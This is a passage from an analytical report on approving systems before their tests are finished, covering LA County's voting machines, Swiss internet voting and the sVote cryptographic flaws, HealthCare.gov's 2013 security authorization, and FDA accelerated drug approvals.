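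Padilla's fallback ballot could be nearly blank, so a voter might have to write in the name of each candidate, which is a lot to ask in a county with long ballots. It helped people who distrusted the machines more than it protected the election as a whole. The state expected about 63 percent of voters to mark ballots by hand at home and return them. The county's later figures of about 1.14 million mail ballots and nearly a million in-person voters put the share closer to 53 percent, so more voters depended on the touchscreens than the state had assumed.

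### The long lines in March

The primary went badly, mostly for reasons unrelated to the defects named in January. In its *VSAP Board Report* (2020), the Los Angeles County Registrar-Recorder/County Clerk acknowledged that 15 percent of voters reported waiting more than two hours. It blamed the electronic pollbooks, the tablets that staff use to look up each voter on arrival. The tablets had trouble synchronizing with the voter database, their search function was too limited for so many voters, and some vote centers had too few tablets. Nearly three-quarters of in-person voters came on the last day.

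The county had an interest in defending the system it had just built, but an outside review by the consultancy Slalom, described by SCVNews (2020), also blamed faulty pollbooks, along with staff shortages, poor training and weak management of vendors. The pollbooks were a separate product from another company, so even a flawless test of the voting machines would have done little to shorten the lines.

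The state had known about the jams, however. The county took 1,297 touchscreens out of service, 5.6 percent of those in the field, because of a faulty printer gear. It had known about the gear but had underestimated how many machines were affected. The county said the loss did not lengthen lines, because larger vote centers had spare machines that staff had not turned on. The spares therefore helped protect against the defect, though partly by accident. The state had ordered programming changes, but the county had to replace printer parts.

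### Six years of conditions

The state approved version 2.1 on October 1, 2020, about a month before the general election. It had a gray background behind the "more" button to make the button easier to see, and changes to reduce the jams. SCVNews reported that the jam rate fell from 0.096 percent to 0.0002 percent, which must be a mistake, because the first figure would already have been within the state's limit. Later tests leave little doubt that the machines improved. In 2022, testers counted five jams in 5,000 ballots, half the permitted rate, not counting ballots that voters had to insert more than once. A similar test in January 2026 produced two jams.

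But two years after the first approval, the California Secretary of State's *Los Angeles County Voting Solutions for All People (VSAP 3.0) Staff Report* (2022) still listed encryption as "Unresolved" and called the gap a vulnerability. The county promised another plan. The California Secretary of State (2022) approved version 3.0 on March 31, 2022, and finally required the encryption itself, but only in "the next version". The state reserved the right to order an outside security audit at the county's expense if the county could not add encryption without harming the system's performance.

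The next version took almost four years. Ando (2025), an official in the Secretary of State's office, approved a minor change to version 3.0 in September 2025 and confirmed that the 2022 conditions still applied. The state approved version 4.0 on March 11, 2026. The California Secretary of State's *Los Angeles County Voting Solutions for All People (VSAP 4.0) Staff Report* (2026) no longer lists full disk encryption among the open findings, which suggests that the county has dealt with it, but the staff did not say so.

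The county clearly missed one of the 2022 conditions. The state had explicitly told it to fix every missing or incomplete header comment (a note at the top of a piece of code explaining what it does), but in 2026 the laboratory found 335 that were missing or incomplete. They posed no security risk, but the state approved the new version even though the condition had not been met.

The missing security patches matter more. In 2022 some components lacked current patches, and the county promised to install them "during the next release". The same thing happened in 2026, and the county made the same promise. The county was not necessarily negligent, because the state freezes the software when it builds the official copy for testing. New patches keep appearing after that, so each version is a little out of date before anyone votes on it. A condition that must be met in the next release can therefore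 be postponed indefinitely.

*Security and Telecommunications Test Report* (Nestico, 2026) gives the laboratory's results from retesting version 4.0. The testers found critical and medium-priority vulnerabilities in the network that manages the touchscreens, and these were fixed on the spot. Other weaknesses remained, including expired security certificates. Nestico rated the risk as low because the system is not connected to the internet and the county guards it closely, but added that an election official or a vendor's employee could still reach the flaws.

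That rating depends on physical security and procedures, but the laboratory's reviewers found no documentation of how the county controls the handling and counting of ballots at its central counting site. Later in the same report, the laboratory said it had tested "the documented measures" for that site and found them adequate, and it concluded that all the documentation was satisfactory. State staff listed the missing documents as an unresolved issue, and the county promised to supply them.

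The new approval was also conditional, as Robinson (2026) told county officials the next day in *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26058*. The California Secretary of State (2026) required backup touchscreens, mobile technicians and a report on every jam and error within 30 days of the close of each official count. One item refers to "condition 28 above", but the list has only 24 conditions. Somebody presumably copied the item from an older approval.

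The jam condition worked best because the county had to deliver working software by a fixed date, and the state could measure the result before the next big election. The county could meet the first encryption deadline by submitting a report, and the later deadline moved with the next version's schedule. Jams also annoy voters and attract reporters, while people rarely notice an unencrypted disk until someone exploits it.

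### What paper can and cannot repair

Both approvals were much safer than approving purely electronic machines would have been, because officials could recount paper ballots. In the 2022 tests in Los Angeles, the scanner set aside two printed ballots because their machine-readable codes were distorted or cut off. Staff remade the ballots by the ordinary procedure, and the totals were correct.

But someone needs a reason to look for errors. Erie County officials noticed theirs because the results were absurd, and they might have missed a subtler one. California's 1 percent hand count at least provides a routine check when nothing looks wrong.

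The ballots also have to be the ones that voters cast, so the insecure ballot box was arguably the most worrying finding in January 2020. An attacker who can open the box unnoticed can tamper with the record that officials would use to correct a faulty machine's results.

A printed ballot is good evidence only if the voter has read it. The 2026 approval requires the county to train poll workers to tell voters about checking their choices after the machine prints the ballot and before they cast it.

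## Switzerland's staged authorization of internet voting

Switzerland limited how many people could vote online, and under rules in force from January 2014 the limit rose as the evidence for a system improved. Los Angeles County, by contrast, gave its new machines to every in-person voter at once, subject to conditions. The Swiss approach is the closest precedent in voting for the staged release of AI models.

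The Swiss vote on national questions up to four times a year, and the country's 26 cantons run the voting. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights* (2022), 15 cantons had let some voters vote online since 2004, in more than 300 trials. All 15 included citizens living abroad, whose postal ballots sometimes arrive late or not at all.

### More evidence, more voters

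The limits were in the Swiss Federal Council's *Verordnung über die politischen Rechte* (1978), the national ordinance on political rights, which the government amended in December 2013. The Federal Chancellery, which oversees national votes, set the requirements for systems at each level and circulated a draft of them as the *Technisches Reglement Vote électronique* (2013).

| Share of a canton's voters | Share of the national electorate | Main requirement |
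|---|---|---|
| Up to 30% | Up to 10% | General security rules, and a check by the canton that the results are plausible |
| Up to 50% | Up to 30% | The same, plus individual verifiability |
| 100% | No limit | Individual and universal verifiability |

Citizens living abroad did not count toward any of these limits.

A canton also needed two permissions. The first was a basic license from the Federal Council, the national government. A canton applying for the first time could get a license for at most five votes, and after five consecutive votes without a breakdown it could apply for a longer one. The second was from the Swiss Federal Chancellery, which had to authorize the system before every vote. For the vote of March 4, 2018, the Chancellery's *Conditions de l'essai de vote électronique* (2017) required five cantons to report how many resident voters had signed up, and made authorization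 depend on staying under the 30 and 10 percent limits.

Under the five-vote rule, a record of use without problems counted as evidence in a system's favor. Such a record is reasonable evidence that a system is reliable but, as the Diebold case showed, not that it is secure.

### How to check an encrypted vote

Malicious software on a voter's computer could change her vote before sending it and still show her the choice she made. Individual verifiability lets her detect this. Before the vote, she receives a sheet by post with a different secret code beside each possible answer. When she votes, the server sends back the code for the answer it received, and she compares it with her sheet before confirming. If the software has changed her Yes to a No, the server returns the code for No. The software cannot display the code for Yes instead because it has no access to the sheet. SwissCommunity's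 *Electronic voting greater security thanks to verifiability* announced that all the cantons with internet voting would introduce these codes on March 8, 2015.

In its usual sense, universal verifiability means that anyone can check that the announced result follows from the recorded votes. This is difficult because the votes are secret. To break the link between each vote and the person who cast it, several servers in turn shuffle and re-encrypt the votes before they are decrypted. A dishonest server could replace votes with its own during the shuffle, so each server must supply a zero-knowledge proof that the votes that came out are the same as the votes that went in. Such a proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it.

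The Swiss rules required somewhat less than this. Auditors, rather than the public, checked the proofs, and the guarantee had to hold only if at least one server was honest. In the rules, "complete verifiability" meant individual and universal verifiability together.

### What outsiders found in 2019

Swiss Post, the national postal company, offered the cantons a system called sVote, developed by the Spanish company Scytl. Four cantons had used version 1.0 since 2016. In 2018 Swiss Post proposed version 2.1 for the top level of authorization, which allowed a canton to offer online voting to all its voters.

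In December 2018 the government opened a consultation on ending the trial phase and making the internet a regular way to vote.

The rules for the top level required Swiss Post to publish the source code and let anybody study it and write about it. The company published the code and specification but asked readers to sign an agreement not to disclose a vulnerability until 45 days after their last exchange with the company about it. Copies soon circulated freely, and a group of cryptographers worked from those. In early 2019, Swiss Post also invited outsiders to attack the new system in a public intrusion test. The cryptographers found flaws in the system by reading the documents and the code.

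Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *Ceci n’est pas une preuve*, reported on March 12 that a server could alter votes during the shuffle and still produce a proof that passed the auditors' check. The weakness was in a step called a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The server fixes a number in advance without revealing it, and must not be able to change it afterwards. To commit to a number a, it picks a random number r and publishes

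C = H^r · G^a

where H and G are public numbers. This binds the server only if it does not know the exponent e for which G = H^e. If it does know e, it can claim that it committed to some other number b, by revealing r + e(a − b) in place of r. The formula gives the same C, so the envelope appears unopened.

The system did its arithmetic modulo a 2,048-bit prime number, which makes it impractical to calculate e from G and H. But in Swiss Post's code, each server created G and H by raising a known base to random exponents. The server could therefore use the exponents to calculate e, and auditors could not tell whether it had erased them. Another researcher, Haenni, independently noticed the same problem.

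Haines, Lewis and colleagues, in *How not to prove your election outcome*, a fuller analysis from 2020, described several other ways to cheat:

- Some proofs left out part of the statement they were supposed to prove when they computed a random-looking challenge. A cheat could then fix the challenge first and choose a false statement to fit it. A dishonest server could use this to turn valid votes into nonsense that nobody would count. Malicious software on a voter's computer could do the same to her vote while she received all the right codes.
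- One proof covered the product of a voter's codes and not each code separately. Knowing that two numbers multiply to 30 does not tell you that they are 5 and 6. Software could change the answer to an important question, return the correct code for it, and push the error into the code for a question she cared about less.
- A single dishonest server working with software on the voter's computer could change a vote and return every code correctly, if somebody had also rigged the numbers that represented the answers.

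These attacks vary in seriousness. Unusually many nonsense votes would at least make officials suspicious, and the researchers were unsure whether the second attack would work in practice. Most of the attacks also required control of one of the system's own servers or of voters' computers, much as the Diebold attacks required access to a memory card. That requirement is a weaker defense of the system here than it was in California, because complete verifiability is meant to ensure that nobody has to trust those computers. Swiss Post was relying on that property in asking for permission to serve whole cantons.

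### The flaw in the version already in use

Nobody had yet voted with version 2.1, so most of these flaws had not put any votes at risk. But Haines and colleagues found that version 1.0, which four cantons had been using in binding votes for about three years, also had one of the flaws. Their report to the Chancellery on that version described a problem very similar to the multiplied codes. There, the software happened to have a partial defense, because it refused to return any codes if one of them was invalid.

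Version 1.0 was certified for up to 50 percent of a canton's voters, according to Haines and colleagues. The Swiss Federal Chancellery writes that no canton ever met the requirements for going above 30 percent. The system was therefore certified to a higher level than the cantons' licenses required, but it still had flaws.

The share of resident voters allowed to vote online peaked at just under 2.5 percent on February 10, 2019, a month before the first report. This figure covers both sVote and a separate system run by the canton of Geneva. The national limit was 10 percent, so the share stayed low more because the cantons were cautious, or progress was slow, than because of the limit.

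The limits were too loose to protect a close result. Suppose a national vote is tied, 10 percent of the votes are electronic, and these are also evenly split. An attacker who turns every electronic Yes into a No changes the result from 50–50 to 45–55. In a canton where 30 percent vote online, the same attack produces 35–65. Even if only 2.5 percent of votes were electronic, the attack could decide a vote within about a percentage point of a tie. The cantons' plausibility checks, such as comparing electronic votes with postal ones, would probably expose swings this large, but an attacker who needed only a few hundred votes could change them less conspicuously.

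The bigger mistake was the order of the tests. Switzerland required its most effective test, publishing the code, only at the last level. If Swiss Post had been required to publish the code in 2016, outsiders could have found the flaw in version 1.0 before anybody voted with it. Leaving publication until last made sense if the aim was to put the most effort where the most people were exposed, but publishing code costs little compared with building a voting system. Publication was not strictly a postponed test, because the rules did not require it at the lower levels, but the effect on voters in those four cantons was much the same.

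Once the flaws were known, the Swiss arrangements worked well. No canton used any version of sVote in the national vote of May 2019, about two months after the first report, or in the parliamentary elections that October. California's six-month rule would have kept a condemned machine in use over a similar period. The Swiss Chancellery had to approve the system afresh for each vote, so the system could not stay approved for long after evidence against it emerged. Residents could also go back to voting by post or in person without their cantons having to buy anything.

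Swiss Post and Geneva withdrew their systems in mid-2019, which left Switzerland without internet voting. On June 26 the government shelved its plan to end the trial phase and make internet voting permanent. Most cantons had supported the change, but even the political parties that liked the idea thought it was too early.

### Why certification had missed the flaws

The 2013 rules required an independent, accredited body to confirm that a system was secure. The canton had to arrange this, either itself or through the company that operated the system, so an operator could end up choosing and paying its own examiner, as American manufacturers do. The Swiss Federal Chancellery later concluded that these reviews "have not been effective", because publication had revealed significant flaws that the earlier evaluations and certifications had not.

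Haines and colleagues found a mismatch in Swiss Post's documents that may help explain how this can happen. The formal proof of the system's security described a method for proving correct decryption that appeared sound. But the specification described a different, flawed method, and the programmers had followed the specification. An examiner could therefore have checked the security proof carefully and found no mistake without examining the method the system used.

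The other components had a similar problem. Cryptographers had proved many of them secure, but under assumptions that sVote did not meet. The published shuffle method, for example, is sound as long as no server knows the secret exponents. To catch the flaw, an examiner had to compare the assumptions in an academic paper with what a few lines of code did. Certification bodies that work through a list of requirements are not well suited to this kind of comparison. CIBER had worked from such a list and missed most of the Diebold bugs.

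### Stricter tests and a single limit

The government told the Chancellery in June 2019 to redesign the trials with the cantons. The new rules took effect on July 1, 2022, and differ from the old ones in four main ways:

- Every system must be completely verifiable, however few people use it.
- The Chancellery, and not the canton or the operator, commissions most of the examinations.
- The operator must publish its code and documents and pay rewards to people who report useful flaws.
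- No canton may admit more than 30 percent of its voters, or the country more than 10 percent, even with a completely verifiable system.

Switzerland thus gave up the distinctive feature of its scheme, which let a canton with better evidence offer internet voting to more voters. A canton must now meet the standard of evidence once required for offering it to all voters before it can offer it to any, and the lowest of the old limits applies to all cantons. The Chancellery can propose higher limits after a review, but passing a technical test is not enough, because the review considers public trust, the political climate and how smoothly the trials have run.

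The national government expected modest one-off costs of about 1.25 million Swiss francs for the first stage of the redesign, with the new examinations among the main expenses.

In 2020, Swiss Post bought the rights from Scytl to develop the system independently, then reworked it. Outsiders could study the new version before anyone used it. In *A privacy attack on the SwissPost e-voting system*, Cortier, Debant and Gaudry found that dishonest authorities could learn, undetected, how several voters of their choice had voted, even if the required number of authorities were honest.

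Haines, Pereira and Teague (2022), three of the people who had broken the old system, also examined its replacement. In *Report on the Swiss Post e-Voting System*, written in March 2022, a little over three months before the new rules took effect, they saw continuing improvement but still found significant gaps. The clearer documents had exposed problems that the old ones had hidden, and the reviewers were still raising questions faster than they were settling them. Swiss Post had originally aimed for 2022, but the cantons did not resume internet voting until 2023, so this time the launch was delayed rather than the testing cut short.

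The national government and the cantons had agreed on a long catalog of improvements but required only the first group before trials could resume. They expected the remaining measures to cost the cantons another 3.4 to 4.1 million francs, roughly three times as much as the first group. The government also deferred the more fundamental objections raised in its consultation, including disagreements over how to divide responsibilities and whether the code should be under an open-source license. Limited use while this work continues is easier to defend than California's approval in 2006, because independent examiners had already studied the core of the Swiss system.

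### Basel's unreadable votes

By March 2026 four cantons were taking part: Basel-Stadt, St. Gallen, Thurgau and Graubünden. Swiss IT Magazine's *Kanton Luzern startet mit E-Voting* reported that Lucerne was joining them, and that Thurgau, which had offered online voting only to its citizens abroad, was extending it to some residents from March. Swiss Post has also continued to invite attacks on its e-voting system, offering rewards of up to 250,000 francs in the summer of 2025. In August 2026 it said its latest test had found no critical flaw and one high-risk issue, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026).

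On March 8, 2026, five months before that test, officials in Basel-Stadt's trial could not open their electronic ballot box or count the 2,048 votes in it. They tried three USB sticks with the correct code, and none worked, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel*. The failure had nothing to do with mathematical proofs.

The canton said the fault was in its own access to the system, not in Swiss Post's software. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund bleibt trotz Panne in Basel-Stadt auf Kurs beim E-Voting* (2026) reported that the other three cantons had decrypted their votes without trouble. Basel-Stadt planned to commission an outside investigation and suspend its trials until the end of the year, and prosecutors opened a criminal case. The Chancellery said the margins were too wide for the missing votes to have changed the results, but acknowledged that the failure had violated those voters'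 political rights. It asked the other cantons to review how they protect their keys and otherwise kept to its plans.

A small trial is supposed to make this kind of failure tolerable, and it did for the country as a whole, but it didn't help the individual voters. One woman abroad tried to vote another way as soon as she heard of the problem, and her canton, Basel-Stadt, told her it was too late. Basel-Stadt had offered online voting to about 10,300 citizens abroad and 30 voters with disabilities. The 30 and 10 percent limits count neither group, so they had not restricted the canton's use of the system.

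## HealthCare.gov's launch before its security tests were finished

Before a US government agency starts using a computer system, a senior official must sign an authorization to operate, a written acceptance of the system's remaining security risks. On September 27, 2013, Marilyn Tavenner, the head of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), signed one for HealthCare.gov, the agency's website where people in 34 states were to buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. Her staff had told her in writing that the site's security testing was only partly complete. The site opened four days after she signed.

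### What an authorization to operate means

*Testimony of Waylon Krush to the United States House of Representatives* describes the federal process in six steps. An agency first classifies the system by how sensitive its data are. It then selects security controls, such as password rules and firewalls, and puts them in place. Testers assess the controls, an official decides whether to authorize the system, and the agency monitors it from then on.

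Testers rank the weaknesses they find as high, moderate or low risk. The official can authorize a system with known weaknesses, because authorization means accepting a risk rather than declaring the system sound. The agency keeps a dated list of repairs, officially a "plan of action and milestones". According to *Healthcare.Gov* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, CMS staff had to draw up such a list within 30 days of an outside assessment. They had to track it monthly until they had confirmed that each weakness was gone.

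Postponed fixes are therefore routine in federal computing, but postponed tests fit the process less well, because an official cannot assess the risk of a weakness that nobody has looked for. Under CMS's own guide, officials were to refuse authorization if a high-risk finding was still open or the security assessment was missing. According to a January 2014 letter to Tavenner, reproduced by Vote Smart (2014), her interim authorization also appeared to contradict federal guidance.

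### Why nobody could test the whole site

HealthCare.gov relied on two large systems. The marketplace system was to have three main modules, for enrolling customers, managing insurers' plans and handling payments. The data hub checked details that applicants entered, such as income and citizenship, against other agencies' records.

Officials worried about the hub first. HHS OIG (2013), the inspector general's office at CMS's parent department, noted that CMS had moved some key security targets to later dates between March and July. FCW's *HHS goes to the wire testing health insurance exchange IT* (2013) reported that the hub's assessment had slipped from June to August. The inspector general warned that further delays could force CMS to decide without fully knowing the risks. The hub passed its assessment on August 23 with no high-risk findings.

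The marketplace system was in worse shape. Developers were still writing the software in September, so CMS gave outside testers only very limited access. The testers never had a finished system to examine. They had to test different modules in different environments, and the modules often did not work properly. They looked only at the enrollment module because it was the only one of the three due to open on October 1.

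CMS also told the testers not to test the operating systems and network equipment, which contractors supplied as a cloud service. The department later pointed out that CMS had assessed and authorized them separately, in November 2012 and January 2013. GAO replied that controls that work in one part of a system may not be enough once that part is connected to others.

CMS believed that a particular subcontractor managed the rules for HealthCare.gov's firewall. But the subcontractor's contract did not mention the job, and its staff thought another company was doing it. Separate tests of each company's work could easily miss a gap like this.

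### Who signed

On September 3, CMS's chief information officer accepted the risks of two smaller modules, for health plans and dental coverage, although two high-risk findings were still unresolved. CMS later took both modules offline because it could not fix the problems by October 1. Nextgov's *HealthCare.gov launched with security risks, documents show* (2013) reports that Henry Chao, the deputy chief information officer, told congressional investigators that nobody had informed him of the high-risk findings before he recommended authorization.

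Teresa Fryer, CMS's chief information security officer, recommended refusing authorization for the main system, as she later testified at a House Oversight Committee hearing published as *HHS' Own Security Concerns About HealthCare.gov* (2014). On September 20 she briefed her superior, chief information officer Tony Trenkle, and two officials from the parent department. Four days later she drafted a memo stating that there was "no confidence" the system would protect personal information and that it had never undergone complete end-to-end testing.

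Fryer never finished or sent the memo, and she testified that she had still been checking its contents. According to Nextgov's *HealthCare.gov Is Secure, Says CMS Official Who Voiced Early Concerns* (2014), she said she dropped it because the agency had introduced safeguards that made her less worried about the data and because the decision had moved up to Tavenner. Trenkle shared Fryer's concerns and did not sign the authorization either.

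Frank Baitman, the department's chief information officer, defended the move, saying that the head of an agency is well placed to judge how much risk is acceptable. That is reasonable, since Tavenner was responsible for the insurance program as well as its computers. But Fryer, Baitman and the department's security chief all testified that they had never briefed her on the site's security.

Tavenner instead had a memo from Chao and James Kerr, another CMS official. They wrote that the contractor had not been able to test all the controls "in one complete version of the system", and that the resulting uncertainty could "be deemed as a high risk", according to ABC News' *Memo Warns of 'Security Risks' With Health Exchange* (2013). CBS News quoted their conclusion that the agency had to accept and mitigate this risk "to support the Marketplace Day 1 operations".

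The authorization came with these conditions:

- It lasted six months.
- CMS had to conduct a full security assessment, covering all three main modules, within 60 to 90 days of October 1.
- In the meantime, a dedicated security team would monitor the system and scan it every week, as Security Magazine reported.

Three senior technical officials signed a page setting out the six-month program of monitoring and testing, according to Associated Press' *HealthCare.gov security issues surface* (2013). The Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee said Fryer had refused to sign the authorization but agreed to sign a document acknowledging the level of risk.

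CMS made a similar decision about the states, which had to show that their own systems were secure before connecting to the data hub. Thirty-eight met the requirements and received three-year permissions. Mississippi, Oklahoma, Utah and West Virginia did not, and CMS gave them 60 days and a list of tasks. The problems in such cases included open high-risk findings and the lack of an independent assessment. CMS let all the states connect because it considered this critically important. It says all four later fixed the problems and received three-year permissions.

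### The December test

Contractors completed the postponed assessment on December 18, 78 days after the launch. It was on time, unlike many of the trials that drug companies promise to finish after approval. Fryer testified in January that the assessment had been an end-to-end test with no high-risk findings left open, and that she would now recommend authorizing the system.

The test was narrower than the one Tavenner had ordered. It covered only the enrollment module, because CMS had not finished building the other two. The main text of GAO's report calls the test a complete assessment of the enrollment module, but a table lists it as partial and notes that it left out operating systems and network hardware.

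ABC News' *Security Risks Seen at HealthCare.gov Ahead of Sign-Up Deadline* (2013) reported that Fryer had also told the committee about two high-risk findings from testing in the preceding weeks. CMS had shut down part of the site in response to one of them. So her statement that no high-risk findings were "open" on December 18 did not mean that the testers had found none. Under CMS's guide, either finding would have been a reason to refuse authorization in September. Developers kept changing the software after the launch, so the flaws may not have been there on October 1. But people had been entering personal information for weeks before the testers found them.

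### What was still wrong a year later

In March 2014 contractors tested the enrollment and plan-management modules, but again did not test the operating systems or network hardware. The department said a fifth test in June included some servers and border devices, but GAO still considered the testing incomplete.

GAO's auditors also examined the system themselves, and in September 2014 they reported several basic weaknesses:

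- CMS did not always require strong passwords.
- It had not installed security patches consistently, and some critical systems ran software that the vendor no longer supported.
- Machines that supported the marketplace could reach the public internet, which would make it easier for an intruder to send stolen data out.
- A contractor had not configured the administrative network securely.
- The backup site meant to take over after a disaster was not ready.

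GAO made 22 technical recommendations and six broader ones. The department accepted all the technical ones and said it had resolved or mitigated most of them or would review them further before the next enrollment period. GAO's follow-up report, *HEALTHCARE.GOV* (March 2016), again called for stronger security and privacy controls.

In July 2014 an intruder put malicious software on a test server connected with the site, and the department announced this on September 4. The government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, examined copies of the server. Its director told Congress that her team had found no sign that the intruder had seen personal information, taken any data or moved to other machines (House Oversight Committee, *Examining Obamacare's Failures in Security, Accountability, and Transparency*, 2015).

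Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, added that the server held no personal information and that the attack had not targeted HealthCare.gov alone. Darrell Issa, the Republican chairman, complained that CMS had taken nearly two months to notice. His figure seems too high, since he also dated the attack to late July, about six weeks at most before the announcement. Even so, an intruder apparently went unnoticed for weeks on a project whose managers were relying heavily on monitoring.

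At the same hearing, Gregory Wilshusen of GAO said that CMS had told his office about 13 security incidents but had not given it the incident reports. In at least one incident, a technical fault had shown someone's personal information to another consumer. Tavenner said this did not contradict her testimony, because she had said only that nobody had accessed personal information maliciously.

### The officials' defense

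The department never accepted GAO's conclusion that CMS had taken "significant" security risks. It argued that testers had examined every piece of the marketplace that went live on October 1 and that no high-risk findings were open. GAO didn't dispute that the pieces had been tested, but objected that nobody had tested them together. The department's position is also hard to reconcile with the memo Tavenner received, in which her staff described the uncertainty as potentially a high risk.

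CMS also relied on its monitoring. Fryer testified that the weekly scans, simulated attacks and continuous monitoring went beyond what was usually required. These are good interim safeguards, and better than the paperwork that protects voters under the election agency's emergency waiver. But they did not prevent the weaknesses GAO found the following year, several of which were fairly ordinary, such as missing patches.

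The launch date is a more persuasive excuse. A fact sheet from the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority called the date "arbitrary". The law required marketplaces to be running by January 1, 2014, and CMS had chosen to open enrollment on October 1. But people needed time to apply before coverage began in January. If CMS had waited for the test that finished on December 18, applicants would have had only two weeks.

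A smaller launch would probably have been the best compromise. Baitman had raised the idea at a meeting around September 10, based on his experience in the private sector, where companies often open a new site to a limited group first. He stressed that he was raising it for discussion, not recommending it, because he did not know the system in detail. CMS could have opened the site to a few states while testers worked on a stable version. It had already shown that it could launch with less than it had planned when it removed the two unsafe modules.

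Officials most often pointed out that nobody had stolen any personal data. In January 2014, Fryer, Baitman and the department's security chief each testified that there had been no successful attacks, and in September Tavenner said that nobody had maliciously accessed personal information through the site. Cummings contrasted this record with the theft of data on up to 110 million customers of the retailer Target.

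This outcome is good news, but it is weak evidence that the decision to launch was sound. If launching in this way carried a one-in-ten chance of a serious theft in the first year, nine out of ten such launches would still end the year without one, and the officials responsible could give the same testimony. Their assurance also depended on CMS noticing any theft that occurred. US-CERT's director acknowledged that her team had not tested the site for vulnerabilities or seen details of CMS's own scans.

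The comparison with Target shows that large companies get hacked too, which nobody disputed. Issa had raised Target in opening the January hearing, before Cummings spoke, and argued that shoppers there can pay cash, whereas the law required people to have health insurance. He overstated the point, since some people were exempt and others already had coverage. But many people who needed insurance had little choice but to hand over their details, and few of them could have known that the tests were unfinished.

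### What happens when the date passes

Tavenner's authorization expired automatically, a stricter condition than California set for Diebold in 2006. But the six months ran out in late March 2014, a few days before enrollment closed on March 31. So many people were applying that the government gave extensions to those who had started but not finished. CMS would have had to shut down its own website in the program's busiest week to enforce the expiry. CMS had promised the tests, and it would also decide what to do if they were late.

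The Defense Department is in a stronger position with its contractors. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program, whose rules took effect in December 2024, companies that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements. A company that falls short can receive a conditional status if it scores at least 88 out of 110 and meets the most important requirements. It then has 180 days to fix the failures and pass a second check.

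If the company misses the deadline, its conditional status expires. It cannot win new contracts that require that level of security until it qualifies again, and the department can apply its normal contractual remedies to existing work. Only fixes can be postponed, because the assessment has to cover every requirement before the company gets even a conditional status. The department can usually hire another contractor, whereas people in 34 states had no federal marketplace other than HealthCare.gov.

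## Medicines and antibody tests sold before confirming studies

The voting machine and HealthCare.gov cases involve only a handful of decisions, each made in different circumstances. American drug regulators have made hundreds of early approval decisions under the same rule, so researchers can count how often companies finish the studies they promise and how often the results justify the early approval.

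Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant "accelerated approval" to a drug for a serious illness if the drug offers an advantage over existing treatments. Normally a company must first show that its drug helps patients, for example by keeping them alive longer. Under accelerated approval it can instead show an effect on an earlier measure that the FDA considers reasonably likely to predict such a benefit. This measure is often a surrogate endpoint, such as the shrinking of a tumor. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the benefit is real, usually while selling the drug.

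The confirmatory trial is a postponed test. The company and the FDA agree on a date for it, but the approval doesn't expire when that date passes. The approval ends only if the FDA withdraws it or the company gives it up.

### What patients gain

A trial that measures survival must run until enough patients have died, which can take years, whereas a scan may show within months that a tumor has shrunk. A patient with eighteen months to live cannot wait for the survival results. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a critical report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), accepts that accelerated approval holds promise for patients who lack adequate treatments. In the best case, the company finishes its trial promptly and confirms the benefit, and patients have had an effective drug in the meantime.

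The argument for early approval depends on how well the early measure predicts benefit to the patient. If a drug shrinks a tumor but doesn't help the patient live longer, early approval has exposed her to side effects and given her false hope.

### How many companies finish their trials

By the end of 2021, the FDA's drug center had granted accelerated approval to 278 drug applications. The inspector general found that 104 of them still had unfinished confirmatory trials as of May 2022. For 35 of those 104, at least one trial had passed its original completion date, and for four of these the trials were five to nearly twelve years late.

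The inspector general found that about a third of the 104 unfinished cases had missed their dates, which is about one in eight of all 278 approvals. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, overstated this by reporting that more than a third of accelerated approvals had missed their dates. But the inspector general's count leaves out trials that companies finished late. According to HCPLive, a later study in *JAMA Health Forum* found that companies had not completed most confirmatory trials by the agreed time. The researchers could not identify the reasons for the delays, but they noted that manufacturers "face few consequences" for them.

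Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programs, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on the 18 drugs behind the 35 late cases. Some of that money may have bought effective treatment, but nobody knew how much. The spending averaged about $1 billion per drug over the four years, and a company that finishes its trial risks losing sales on that scale if the drug turns out not to work.

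The inspector general also found that 13 percent of all accelerated approvals had ended in withdrawal. Half of these withdrawals had happened since January 2021, a period of under two years, and the other half over the previous 28 years.

### How many cancer drugs turned out to help

A finished trial helps patients only if it measures something they care about. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, studied cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. Because one drug may treat several cancers, they counted each use separately. They found 46 uses for which the drug's maker had had more than five years to complete its trials.

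Liu and colleagues reported that for 20 of the 46 (43 percent), the trials showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. For 19 (41 percent), they did not. The trials for the other seven were still running after a median of 6.3 years. OncLive noted that the researchers relied on published results, which may make the drugs look better than they are.

For the 20 successes, early approval gave patients an effective drug sooner, possibly by several years. The 19 failures are harder to interpret, because a trial that finds no improvement does not prove that a drug is useless. But patients had been taking these drugs for years based on a prediction that the trials did not confirm.

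*Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), an article from the American Association for Cancer Research, reports that 22 percent of the 46 uses, or ten, had lost their approval. At least nine uses with no demonstrated benefit had therefore kept theirs. One reason may be that the FDA often accepts another early measure as confirmation. In a larger group of drugs studied by Liu and colleagues, 29 of the 48 conversions from accelerated to regular approval relied on surrogate measures. A company can therefore finish its postponed test and satisfy the FDA without anyone learning whether its drug helps people live longer.

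AACR reported that the time to withdraw a drug without clinical benefit fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over 2013–2017. Some of this drop is probably due to the study's timing. When it appeared in 2024, a drug approved in 2017 had been on sale for seven years at most, so slower withdrawals could not have been counted yet. The time to convert successful drugs to regular approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6.

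One specialist quoted by Medical Xpress (2024) said doctors should tell patients exactly what the evidence is, such as a shrinking tumor, and "shouldn't overpromise".

### Makena's failed trial

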